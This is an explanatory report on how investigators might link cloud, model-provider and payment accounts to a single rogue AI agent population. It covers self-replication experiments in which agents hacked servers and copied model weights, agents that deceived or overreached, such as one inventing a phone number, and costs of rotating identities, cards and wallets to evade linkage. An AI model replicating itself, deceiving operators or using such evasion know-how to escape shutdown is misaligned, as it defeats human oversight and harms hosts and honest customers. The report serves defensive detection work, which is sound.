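# Indicators that could link cloud accounts to a single rogue AI agent population

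## What a rogue agent population is and where its accounts would be seen

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own without the permission of any person or organisation responsible for it. Today's agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Both are software, so an agent with the right access can copy itself to another computer, and the copy can do the same.

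Every copy of a rogue agent needs a computer to run on. Few computers on the internet can run a capable model, and most people reach the suitable ones through accounts with cloud hosts, firms that rent out graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour, and model providers, which answer queries to their models for a fee. If a rogue agent spread this way, investigators would face scattered accounts under different names and have to judge which ones serve the same agent. They would work from indicators, which are observable facts that accounts under the same control may share, such as a payment card, an identity document, a network address or a passage of code.

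### Copies, lineages and populations

What counts as a copy depends on how much of the agent has to move. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard. The agent must, without human supervision, deploy a complete working replica on other machines, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its application code and its runtime environment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, points out that an agent relying on a commercial model would only have to keep its access to one or more providers and would not need to steal weights. A copy then consists of a scaffold, a working key to the model, and the agent's memory, which is the text files or databases where it keeps instructions, plans and credentials between sessions.

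A copy can run on a different model from its parent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the security lab Palisade Research in which Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, installed Qwen on the machines they took over.

A rogue agent's lineage is all the copies that descend from it, including modified copies and those that have lost contact with the rest. Its population is the running copies in that lineage that still share goals, memory, funds or communication. A copy that loses touch with the others, earns its own money and drifts to other goals is still part of the lineage but no longer part of the population. This distinction matters because inherited instructions are evidence that two copies share a lineage, while a shared wallet is evidence that two accounts belong together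 now.

Bollinger and colleagues use "lineage" differently, to mean an agent's link back to the lab that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment that gave it autonomy. They expect investigators to be able to trace that link early on but to lose it as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. Descent from agent to agent is separate, and an investigator could establish it without learning where the first agent came from.

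*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as requiring a self-sustaining population, one that outlives its original task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. The population must also be in an environment where no party has the authority to shut down the whole population.

### Four ways to get compute

A rogue agent could open accounts itself, take over accounts that honest customers opened, break into machines, or use stolen keys to a commercial model. These four routes leave very different evidence.

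| Route | Whose account is it? | What describes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the agent opens | The agent's, under whatever name it gave | Sign-up details, payment, connections and activity |
| Hijacked accounts | An honest customer's | Connections and activity after the takeover |
| Machines the agent breaks into | None of the agent's own, though the victim may rent the machine through an account | Files, processes and traffic on the machine |
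| Model access through stolen keys | The key owner's, at the model provider | Prompts, outputs, timing and source addresses |

Opening accounts gives an investigator the most to work with, since the agent has to supply every detail itself. Renting the hardware is fairly inexpensive. Air and colleagues put a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that runs the smaller models in their experiment, at $1 to $2 an hour, and the two newer H100s that their largest model needs at $5 to $8. Over a thirty-day month, each copy would cost roughly $700 to $1,400 on the A100 or $3,600 to $5,800 on the H100s. Agents can already manage parts of the paperwork. Bollinger and colleagues cite one benchmark in which models deployed instances at cloud providers, and a trial in which an agent developed and published an iPhone app for about $1,000 with almost no human help. In another case from the same project,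 an agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until someone read the logs.

When an account is hijacked, half of this evidence misleads the investigator, because the name, card and document are genuine but belong to the victim. Registration records may show no link between two accounts that the same agent has hijacked. They may also show many links between two accounts it has not hijacked, because one company owns both. Stolen model keys cause the same problem, and several unrelated thieves may also use keys from one shared pool.

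Agents that break into a machine may leave no account to examine. If the victim owns the hardware, the only evidence is whatever remains on the disk and in the network logs. If the victim rents it, the host has an account, but it belongs to the victim, and comparing it with other accounts would at best show what made those customers vulnerable.

### The standing of the threat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the rogue replication threat model in November 2024. As Air and colleagues recount, it defined autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Developers have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in a 2024 revision and removed it from the list of thresholds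 in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked risks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

Agents have meanwhile become better at setting up copies of models on servers they break into. In the Palisade experiment, researchers gave an agent one prompt to get into a target server, obtain login credentials and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. A run counted as a success once the copy answered queries. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs (2 of 36). Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81% (29 of 36). OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs.

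These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs, while Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it overstates how often the commercially available model would succeed if someone gave it the same prompt.

Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but mostly failed to move the weights and start the copy. Nearly all the progress from 6% to 81% therefore came in the copying. An agent on a rented machine still needs to copy itself but does not need to break in, so the improvement should carry over to accounts that an agent opens. Palisade did not test whether an agent could open an account, pay for it or pass an identity check.

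Palisade also demonstrated a replication chain across borders once. Starting from one prompt on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different weakness each time and passing on the original prompt with the weights and scaffold. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the last replica, which could have continued. In repeated trials of later hops, run in containers with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, success fell to 9% at the second hop and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

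The researchers acknowledge that the targets were easy to attack. Each web application had a single easy flaw, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and kept login credentials where real applications rarely keep them. The agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, exploitable GPU servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Results from the public simulator that Palisade built from its measurements call for the same caution. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports 13,000 replicas of an Opus-driven agent within twelve simulated hours. That figure depends on an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call it an upper limit.

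According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", and whether they would try. It used the term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could run entirely on the company's own machines, with no outside account.

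METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating adversaries than at engineering. They often deceived or overreached to get through a hard task, but METR knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

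There are reasons to treat this finding with caution. Participating companies could withdraw without announcement and redact their own information, and METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. METR stands by its conclusions, but the assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and it expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding also concerns a company that can read all the logs and switch off its own machines, and no one has that access and control across a dozen cloud hosts.

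The public record up to November 2026 contains no confirmed self-sustaining population of rogue agents in the wild. Bollinger and colleagues stated in June that no real-world incident of the loss of control they study had been confirmed. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) reported that agents had broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but that full escape remained hypothetical. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) traces November outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase to a router installation, a software bug and a capacity problem, although a cabinet secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was involved.

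A lack of reported rogue agent populations is reassuring only to the extent that such populations would be reported. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Companies took a median of 70 days from the first action to disclose an incident, and the exact model and version was disclosed for only 12% of the incidents. A small population that paid its bills and harmed nobody would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

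### Who holds which part of the evidence

A copy of the agent might run on a rented GPU, pay by card and send its harder problems to a commercial model. The host knows the sign-up details, the hours of use and the addresses the machine exchanges data with, but may not be able to see the machine's files. The model provider receives the prompts, which can include the agent's instructions and parts of its memory, but knows little about the machine beyond a network address. The payment processor can see one card used at several merchants, but not what the machines do. An identity checker holds the identity document and photograph, sometimes for several client firms at once. If the copy breaks into a server, the victim has traces of the intrusion and perhaps a complete set of the agent's files, but no account to link them to.

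Palisade's chain illustrates these gaps. Its four machines came from three GPU rental companies, one of which supplied both the American and the Finnish machine. If the tenants had been unrelated companies, each rental company would have had an ordinary customer whose machine received a large file and began serving a model. Air and colleagues list the signals that a replicating agent gives off, including large transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning, but explain that they are hard to use because such transfers and model servers are routine in machine learning. The replicas in their experiment also varied in how they moved the weights, where they put files and how they wrote their startup scripts. The most distinctive element common to the four-country chain was the prompt that every replica inherited, but it was inside the machines, where a host might never look.

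Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, reach a similar view of access. They rate detecting replication across infrastructure as highly valuable, but barely feasible for outsiders and highly feasible with regulatory access. They also note that the firms that hold the best traces are different from the organisations that watch for AI safety risks.

Bollinger and colleagues are most hopeful about traffic to model providers, because they argue that the reasoning of any frontier-level agent has to pass through a small number of companies. This holds for agents that depend on hosted models, which for now are the more capable ones. It doesn't hold for more self-sufficient agents such as Palisade's Qwen replicas, which ran their own weights and needed no outside service once the transfer was complete, so a model provider would have received no traffic from them. Bollinger and colleagues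 accept that outside observers will see less as agents move to local hardware.

### Same tool, same model, same controller

Two accounts can match because they run the same tool, use the same model, or have the same controller. Only a shared controller makes them one population, but a shared tool or model is much easier to find.

A shared tool is often weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same agent population, because others can download it too. The scaffolds that Palisade used for its Qwen agents are open-source programs that anyone can install. Human hackers use ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated intrusion, according to an FBI alert reported secondhand in AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. Two accounts running ARTEX may therefore have unrelated owners.

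A shared model is even weaker evidence of a link between accounts when the model is popular. A provider serves the same model to all its customers, and in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, where other users can get the same files. Outsiders often can't even compare the models, because few disclosures name them.

The signs of a common controller are current links between the accounts: money from one source, access to one memory, messages between them, and work towards one goal. These links still count if the accounts use different tools. Air and colleagues expect that a capable system might switch to another model or train a smaller one to cut its hardware needs, and in their own runs with Claude, Qwen ended up on the target. Whether two accounts use the same tool or model is therefore weak evidence of whether they share a controller.

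Proof that accounts share a controller also doesn't establish who or what the controller is. If a criminal launched self-copying agents on purpose, their accounts would share funds, prompts and memory files, just as a rogue population's would. Palisade's chain would have looked like the beginning of a rogue population from inside any of its four machines, but a research team had started it and ended it the same day.

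## How to grade an indicator before relying on it

Any two accounts at a cloud host have something in common. Both customers may rent the same type of GPU, connect from the same country and download the same open-source model without ever having heard of each other. If both pay with the same card, an investigator has good reason to look further. Five questions help to tell a telling match from an empty one:

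1. Who can see the indicator?
2. How often do accounts under one controller share it?
3. How often do strangers share it?
4. What does it cost the agent to replace it?
5. Could someone copy it to frame another customer?

The answer to the first question depends on where the investigator works, because hosts, model providers and payment processors each hold different records. If the two accounts are at different firms, both firms must have recorded the same detail and be able to compare their records.

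### The Pyramid of Pain

Rotation means replacing an indicator with a fresh one, so that a new account no longer matches an old one. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble rotating them causes an attacker. Bianco wrote it after the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group called APT1. Defenders were searching their networks for the domain names in the report, and he thought they were neglecting its data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. He argued that defenders look for indicators in order to respond to them, and that a quick enough response stops the attacker from using them. Losing a tool hurts an attacker much more than losing a domain name does.

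The table lists his six levels from easiest to hardest to replace. The last column is an estimate of how an autonomous agent would fare, and no experiment has yet measured it.

| Indicator | Trouble for a human attacker, according to Bianco | Likely trouble for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| File hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) | Almost none, since changing one bit gives a new hash | Almost none |
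| IP address | Very little, and users of an anonymous proxy may not even notice the change | Very little |
| Domain name | Registration, payment and hosting, then up to a day or two before the name works everywhere | Much the same, since outside firms set the pace |
| Traces a tool leaves on a network or machine | Working out what gave the tool away, then reconfiguring it | Less, if the agent can read and edit its own code |
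| Tool | Finding or writing a new one and learning to use it | Less, though a rewritten tool may fail |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (how the attacker works) | Learning new behaviour, the most time-consuming change | Possibly only a new prompt or a different model |

The ranking puts tactics at the top because it assumes that attackers are people, who can't easily drop habits formed over years. In slides on the pyramid, Bianco (2014) describes tactics as the expression of an attacker's training, and retraining as probably the hardest thing an attacker can do. But a language model has already learned many ways of doing most tasks, and may need only an instruction to switch. Palisade's replicas varied in their methods even though no defender was hunting them.

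An agent can't easily change everything about its behaviour. Each copy needs somewhere to run and either model weights or a connection to a model provider, regardless of its prompt. A model may also have habits that the agent doesn't think to hide. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for an agent's preferred domains, quirks of language and default cloud provider. They rate these fingerprints as medium for both feasibility of collection and detection value. However, honest customers who use the same model may show the same habits, so even signs that are hard to change can be weak evidence of who controls an account.

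The pyramid has no level for payment cards or identity documents. Bianco was writing about groups that break into networks, which don't have to sign up as their victim's customers the way an agent renting machines does. Such an agent can write its own software, but it depends on a bank for a card and a government for a passport, and programming skill doesn't speed up either. It could buy stolen or forged ones, but replacing them would then cost the market price plus whatever it spends on those that fail. For an agent that rents, sign-up and payment details may therefore be harder to replace than tools, which Bianco placed near the top.

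Agent memory is also awkward to rotate, because a copy of the agent that deletes the plans and credentials it inherited can no longer use them. Rewording the inherited text would prevent an exact match but could introduce errors.

A second limit of the pyramid is that it ranks indicators by how hard they are to change, and an investigator also has to know how well they identify anyone. Bianco calls hashes the most accurate type of indicator, because two different files almost never have the same one, yet he puts them at the bottom because they are easy to change. Sending fraudulent emails is at the top because it is a tactic, but thousands of unrelated criminals do it. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) builds on Bianco's work and aims for detection that is both accurate and hard to evade.

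### Putting numbers on a match

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how well a shared detail identifies someone. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published it in 1969 for record linkage, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person. The method doesn't require the records to be about people. Users of Splink, a free program based on the method, have also applied it to companies and financial transactions, according to Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023).

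For linking accounts, the method needs two probabilities for each indicator:

- m is the chance that two accounts match on the indicator if they have the same controller.
- u is the chance that they match if they have different controllers.

If the accounts match on the indicator, the likelihood ratio is m/u, which is how many times more often such a match occurs between accounts under one controller than between unrelated accounts. If they don't match, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u), as *WTF is the Fellegi–Sunter Model?* sets out. A ratio above 1 favours a common controller, a ratio below 1 favours separate controllers, and a ratio near 1 is almost no evidence either way.

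Suppose two accounts of one agent use the same payment card in 30% of cases, so m = 0.3, and two unrelated accounts do so once in a million, so u = 0.000001. A shared card then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.000001, or 300,000, which makes it very strong evidence of a common controller. Different cards have a ratio of 0.7/0.999999, or about 0.7. They barely count against a common controller, because an agent that can rotate its cards will usually use different ones anyway.

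In honest records, a mismatched birth date is strong evidence that two records describe different people. In an example from Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, two records of the same person agree on the birth date about 98% of the time (m), with typing errors accounting for the rest. Two different people from a group whose ages span thirty years share a birth date about once in 10,000 pairs (u). A mismatch then has a ratio of about 0.02, meaning it is about 50 times as likely when the records describe different people as when they describe the same person. If an agent invents a new birth date for every account, m falls to about the same level as u. The ratios for a match and a mismatch are then both close to 1, so comparing birth dates gives almost no evidence about whether the same agent controls both accounts.

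The table compares these cases with two others. Only the birth-date figures come from Splink, and the rest are illustrative.

| Comparison | m | u | Ratio if they match | Ratio if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth in honest records | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 9,800 | 0.02 |
| Payment card, agent rotates often | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 300,000 | 0.7 |
| Payment card, agent almost always rotates | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 30,000 | 0.97 |
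| Rented machine big enough for the agent's model | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 0.06 |

An agent that reuses a payment card a tenth as often cuts the value of a match from 300,000 to 30,000, which is still strong evidence. To avoid being linked this way, it must never reuse a card, because a single reuse can link two accounts. Machine size is more useful for ruling accounts out. Many customers rent machines large enough to run the model, so a match is weak evidence, but an account whose machine is too small probably isn't hosting a copy. That holds only if the agent won't accept a smaller, less capable model, and it doesn't apply to accounts the agent uses for other purposes.

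The odds that two accounts have a common controller depend on both the ratio and how rare such pairs are to begin with, which Splink calls the prior, so a ratio of 300,000 doesn't mean odds of 300,000 to 1. Take a host with 100,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to one agent. The host has about 5 billion possible pairs of accounts. If one in a million pairs with different controllers shared a card, perhaps because relatives pay for each other or an agency pays for its clients, there would be about 5,000 such matches. The agent's accounts form 1,225 pairs, and 30% of them, or about 370, would share a card. Only about 7% of the pairs with a shared card would therefore belong to the agent, and counting honest customers who hold several accounts would lower that share. Checking for shared cards narrows 5 billion pairs to a few thousand, and to narrow them further the investigator needs to combine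 the ratios of several indicators.

These numbers are hard to get. A provider can estimate u by comparing random pairs of its own customers, preferably ones who rent similar machines, since two GPU renters are likely to have more in common than two customers picked from the whole list. To estimate m directly, investigators would need a confirmed agent population, and the public record contains none. Splink can instead estimate m from the data by alternating between judging which pairs match and updating the probabilities. But most cloud customers with several accounts are honest and have no reason to change cards, so including them would make the estimate of m too high. The investigator would then read too much into a mismatch and split one population into several.

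### When a match could be planted

The figure for u covers coincidental matches between strangers, but someone can also create a match deliberately. An agent might copy details of an honest customer's accounts to get that customer suspended, or to make investigators distrust a good indicator. It can copy only details that it can both see and reproduce. Anyone who has a scaffold file can put an identical copy on another machine, and the hashes will match. Charging another customer's card requires stolen card details, and passing a live identity check in that customer's name is harder still.

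Bollinger and colleagues give a low detection value to activity that continues for days or runs faster than a person could manage, because others can easily mimic it. Ordinary automated software also runs around the clock, so this sign would have a high u even if nobody were trying to deceive the investigator.

Even a small chance that someone planted a match easily outweighs a very small chance of coincidence. If the shared card has a one in a million chance of arising by accident and a one in 10,000 chance of having been planted, u is about 0.0001 and the ratio falls from 300,000 to about 3,000. An investigator who can't estimate the chance of planting shouldn't rely on a ratio in the hundreds of thousands, however rare the coincidence.

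### What a replacement account costs

An agent can escape a strong indicator by rotating it, if it can afford to. If replacing one account costs c and an account lasts T days before its host suspends it, the agent spends c/T per account per day on rotation. The cost c includes replacing every detail that investigators compare, since a new card does not help if the new account still has the old phone number. It also includes any prepaid balance that the host keeps.

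Whether the rotation cost c/T is high depends on the agent's other costs, and rent is likely to be a large one. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour per GPU, so a server with eight of them would cost $526 a day. If a replacement account costs an illustrative $100, rotation adds $10 a day (2% of the rent) when accounts last ten days and $400 a day (76%) when they last six hours. Rotation costs as much as the rent when accounts last about four and a half hours.

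GPU rental prices vary widely with the hardware and the seller. On 3 December 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed a server with eight RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards, at $3.74 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists eight H100s from Amazon at $47.757 an hour, paid in advance. For the newer B300, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports $7.19 per GPU-hour in late November, down from $7.72 at the end of October but well above $4.55 a year earlier.

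| Server with eight GPUs | Rent per day | Added if accounts last ten days | Added if they last one day | Added if they last six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, Vast.ai | $90 | 11% | 111% | 446% |
| H100, completed rentals | $526 | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| H100, Amazon, prepaid | $1,146 | 1% | 9% | 35% |
| B300, market index | $1,380 | 1% | 7% | 29% |

Rotation therefore adds proportionally more to the costs of an agent on cheap hardware than to those of one on the newest GPUs. The middle rows may understate a new customer's rent, because the $2.74 figure gives more weight to high-volume rentals. The median advertised price in the same week was $3.53, or $678 a day for eight GPUs. At that rent, rotation every six hours would add 59%. EconoTimes cautions that the two measures use different data, so the gap between them isn't a reliable estimate of large customers' discount.

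Some copies need fewer than eight GPUs. Palisade's largest model needs two H100s, which would cost about $132 a day at $2.74 an hour each. Replacing a $100 account every six hours would add $400 a day, about three times the rent. The agent could spread that cost by renting more machines through each account. With ten eight-GPU servers on one account, the same $400 a day would add about 8% to the rent. But a single suspension would then shut down all ten servers, and an account of that size may attract more scrutiny from its host.

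Halving the life of an account costs the agent as much as doubling the price of a new one. Investigators have little control over the price of a stolen card, but a host can decide how soon it acts on a match. This quantifies Bianco's point about responding quickly. A shared card identifies the accounts very well, but if a host takes two weeks to notice it, the agent loses almost no money.

These percentages can't show whether an agent would give up, since that depends on its income. One that earns a small profit from each server might stop at an extra 20%, while one that pays with stolen funds might carry on at 400%. The formula also leaves out delay. If a copy needs an hour to move to a new account and can't start until it loses the old one, an agent whose accounts last six hours spends one hour in seven offline. Each hop in Palisade's chain took an average of 54 minutes, including the break-in,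 so an hour seems a reasonable guess.

The delay may be much longer when GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. An agent that lost its server then might have found no H100 to rent by the hour, even with money and a new identity. A longer contract would secure a machine, but SemiAnalysis notes that terms of three months or more typically require customers to prepay about 25%. At $526 a day, the prepayment for three months is about $11,800, and the agent could lose all of it if the host suspended the account in the first week.

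### Suspending linked accounts together

When a host suspends accounts one at a time, the agent's other copies still have the memory files, the keys to the funds and perhaps the weights, so one of them can open a new account and set up a replacement. The agent pays c each time and otherwise carries on. It may also learn from each loss by comparing the suspended accounts with those that survived to work out which detail gave them away.

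Linking an agent's accounts lets the host suspend them all at once, which leaves no running copy to open another account. Backups of the agent's memory may exist elsewhere, but a stored file doesn't start itself, and anything the copies learned since the last backup is lost. Suppose an agent has ten accounts and its hosts, acting separately, have an even chance of suspending each one on a given day. They would suspend all ten on the same day only about once in a thousand days. A host that had correctly linked all ten could do it in one day.

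By the same calculation, one copy that investigators failed to link, or that runs at a host they didn't contact, can rebuild the rest for the price of nine new accounts. In the $100 example that is $900, less than two days' rent for one server. A joint suspension also makes a mistake more harmful, because an honest customer who happened to match would lose service along with the agent.

While investigators try to find every account, T gets longer, rotation gets easier and the agent can open accounts that they haven't seen. Bianco's advice to respond quickly therefore conflicts with the aim of suspending all the accounts together. Acting at once makes more sense when the agent is doing serious harm or when new accounts are appearing faster than investigators can link them. If the known accounts are stable and the agent is unlikely to rotate the indicator that links them in the meantime, it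 makes more sense to wait.

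## Tracing how the accounts are paid for

Each copy of the agent on a rented machine has to keep paying rent, so its account builds up payment records for as long as the copy runs. A host can compare these records across all its customers without looking inside the machines they rent.

### What a host can compare

Hosts rarely hold full card numbers. A payment processor charges the card for them and typically passes back the first and last digits, the expiry date and a fingerprint, a code it computes from the full number. The same card produces the same fingerprint, so the host can see when two customers paid with one card.

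Two hosts that use different payment processors usually can't match a card by comparing fingerprints directly, because each processor mixes its own secret key into the calculation. The key prevents others from working out a card number from its fingerprint by guessing. In a sixteen-digit number, the first eight digits can identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves seven digits to guess, or ten million possibilities, and a computer can try them all in seconds.

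The two hosts could still compare the card digits that both can see. Suppose each has 100,000 customers, which makes 10 billion pairs across the two hosts, and the cards in 1% of those pairs share an issuer prefix. Of these 100 million pairs, about 10,000 would also share the last four digits by chance. About 170 of those would share the expiry month too, if expiry dates are spread evenly over five years. The resulting list is short enough to check, but a match is far from proof that the two cards are the same.

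A host can also compare other details of how customers pay:

| Detail | What a match could mean | Why unrelated accounts might match | What replacing it costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fingerprint | One card paid for both accounts | Relatives, employers and agencies pay for other people | Another card, and the wait for it |
| Issuer prefix | Both cards came from one issuer | All the issuer's customers with that type of card share it | A relationship with another issuer |
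| Billing address | One person or firm supplied both cards | Households, offices and mail-forwarding firms | Little, unless the issuer checks the address |
| Order of failed charges | Someone tried the same cards in the same order | Two thieves bought the same list of cards | Little, if the agent realises that the host keeps the record |
| Prepaid credit | One purchase or batch of vouchers funded both | Resellers and promotions supply many customers | Any balance it abandons |
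| Refund destination | Unspent money would go back to one place | One agency manages both accounts | The refund |

Failed charges can link accounts, but they are easy to overlook because no money moves. Four cards can be tried in 24 different orders, so if two accounts tried the same four stolen cards in the same order, that is some evidence of one controller. The evidence is much weaker if two separate thieves could have bought the same list and started at the top.

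Refunds are useful to investigators because claiming one can reveal another account linked to the agent. Hosts normally return unspent credit to the card that paid for it. If a host suspends an account with $500 of credit and the card no longer works, the agent has to name another destination to get the money back, which gives investigators a new account to trace. If the agent gives up the refund instead, replacing the suspended account costs it $500 more.

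### One card behind several numbers

A single card can look like several cards even to one host. TabaPay's *Payment Account Reference (PAR)* explains that a customer who adds a card to both Apple Pay and Google Pay can get a different token, or substitute card number, in each. A fingerprint computed from one token won't match one computed from the other.

EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, created the Payment Account Reference to link these tokens to the underlying card number. EMVCo lists fraud screening and anti-money-laundering checks among its uses. The reference is a 29-character code, and each card number has exactly one, according to Mastercard's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry*. It doesn't depend on any processor's secret key, so two hosts that use different processors can compare customers if both obtain it. They would still need a lawful way to share it.

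The reference also survives some attempts at rotation. PCI Security Standards Council's *Is Payment Account Reference (PAR) as defined by EMVCo considered PCI Account* notes that it carries over to successor card numbers on the same customer account, so reporting a card lost and getting a new number would change the fingerprint but not the reference. To get a new reference, the agent would need a new card account, which may involve another identity check.

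Payment references are harder to interpret for virtual cards. Visa's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry* describes one reference that lasts for the life of an account and connects its physical and virtual versions. That clearly covers a plastic card and its copy in a phone. But some firms issue a customer dozens of virtual cards, each with its own full card number, and under Mastercard's one-to-one rule each number could have its own reference. An investigator who finds different references on two virtual cards shouldn't conclude that they have different owners without asking the issuer, which a shared issuer prefix would identify.

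### Following cryptocurrency

Some hosts accept cryptocurrency, which has no issuer that investigators can ask about the payer but often leaves a public record of every payment. A Bitcoin wallet can hold money at many addresses. If no single address holds enough to pay a bill, the wallet combines money from several in one transaction, which must be signed with each address's private key. Investigators therefore assume that one person controls all of those addresses.

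The resulting clusters merge when they share an address. If addresses A and B paid one bill together, and B and C paid another, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C never appeared in the same transaction. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) cites Meiklejohn and colleagues (2013) for this common-input rule and calls it the safest, most effective and most studied way to cluster addresses.

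A second rule is meant to identify change, which is the remainder returned to the payer when the inputs add up to more than the bill. Change often goes to a new address, and an investigator who recognises that address can add it to the payer's cluster. Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed four conditions for recognising change addresses, but *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* (2021) judges them too inaccurate for clustering. *The Complex Community Structure of the Bitcoin Address Correspondence Network* (2021) reviews earlier research that found change rules tend to merge separate groups into enormous ones. A single wrong guess can do this because it adds a stranger's address and everything already in that stranger's cluster.

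The common-input rule fails in the same way when several people pay through one joint transaction. Mixing services arrange such transactions to hide who paid whom. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) explains that one of these transactions can merge all the clusters its inputs legitimately belong to. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value* warns that wrong clusters can lead to missed or even false convictions. A host that relied on a wrong cluster could suspend an honest customer whose only connection with the agent was using the same mixing service.

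Researchers have struggled to measure how often these rules are right, since they seldom know who owns an address. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value* describes an exception in which Nick (2015) used a flaw in BitcoinJ, software for lightweight Bitcoin wallets, to obtain the contents of 37,585 wallets and test clustering against them. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), the common-input rule alone can identify more than 69% of the addresses in wallets stored by lightweight clients, which leaves up to 31% unlinked. That figure doesn't measure how often the rule groups addresses that belong to different people, which is the more harmful error for honest customers.

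*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) still named the lack of ground truth about change outputs as a major obstacle. The 69% figure also comes from ordinary users, and the rule works on them largely because they reuse addresses and combine funds when they don't have to. An agent might not have those habits, although it would have some of them if it used standard wallet software.

On Ethereum and similar networks, an ordinary payment has one sender, so there are no common inputs to compare. Investigators can instead look for a shared deposit address. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal address for paying money in, so two wallets that send funds to the same address are probably topping up the same exchange account. Investigators can also look for a shared funding source, such as one wallet that made the first payment into twenty others. This works only if the source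 is private. An exchange pays withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same few wallets, so treating those wallets as a link would group unrelated customers together.

### Why a shared treasury is hard to give up

An agent can replace a card or a wallet, but it has to fund the replacement. If ten copies share one fund, each new wallet receives its money from that fund, directly or through other wallets. An investigator who has identified the fund can follow its payments to new accounts, including accounts at hosts that have found no other link. If the money passes through an exchange, the investigator can't follow it further unless the exchange discloses which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

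Without the shared fund, each copy would have to pay for its server from its own income, which would make it much more fragile. Suppose each copy pays $526 a day for its server, has an equal chance of earning $1,100 or nothing each day, and starts with two days' rent in reserve. A copy on its own has a one in eight chance of earning nothing for the first three days and losing its server. With ten separate copies, there is a 74% chance that at least one loses its server in that time. If the ten pool their money, they fall short of the total rent only if they have fewer than five paid days out of thirty between them, a chance of about 1 in 34,000.

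The example assumes that the copies earn independently. If they all work for one client who stops paying, pooling helps much less. But a common fund has other uses, such as paying the roughly $11,800 due upfront on a three-month server contract.

The direction of a payment matters when an investigator traces money through a treasury. Anyone can send money to a stranger's wallet, so an agent could cheaply make an honest customer look like one of its copies. Spending from the treasury requires its private keys, so a payment that combines money from the treasury and a customer's wallet is better evidence of a link than a payment from one to the other, unless it is a joint transaction of the kind that mixing services arrange.

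### Automated Libra

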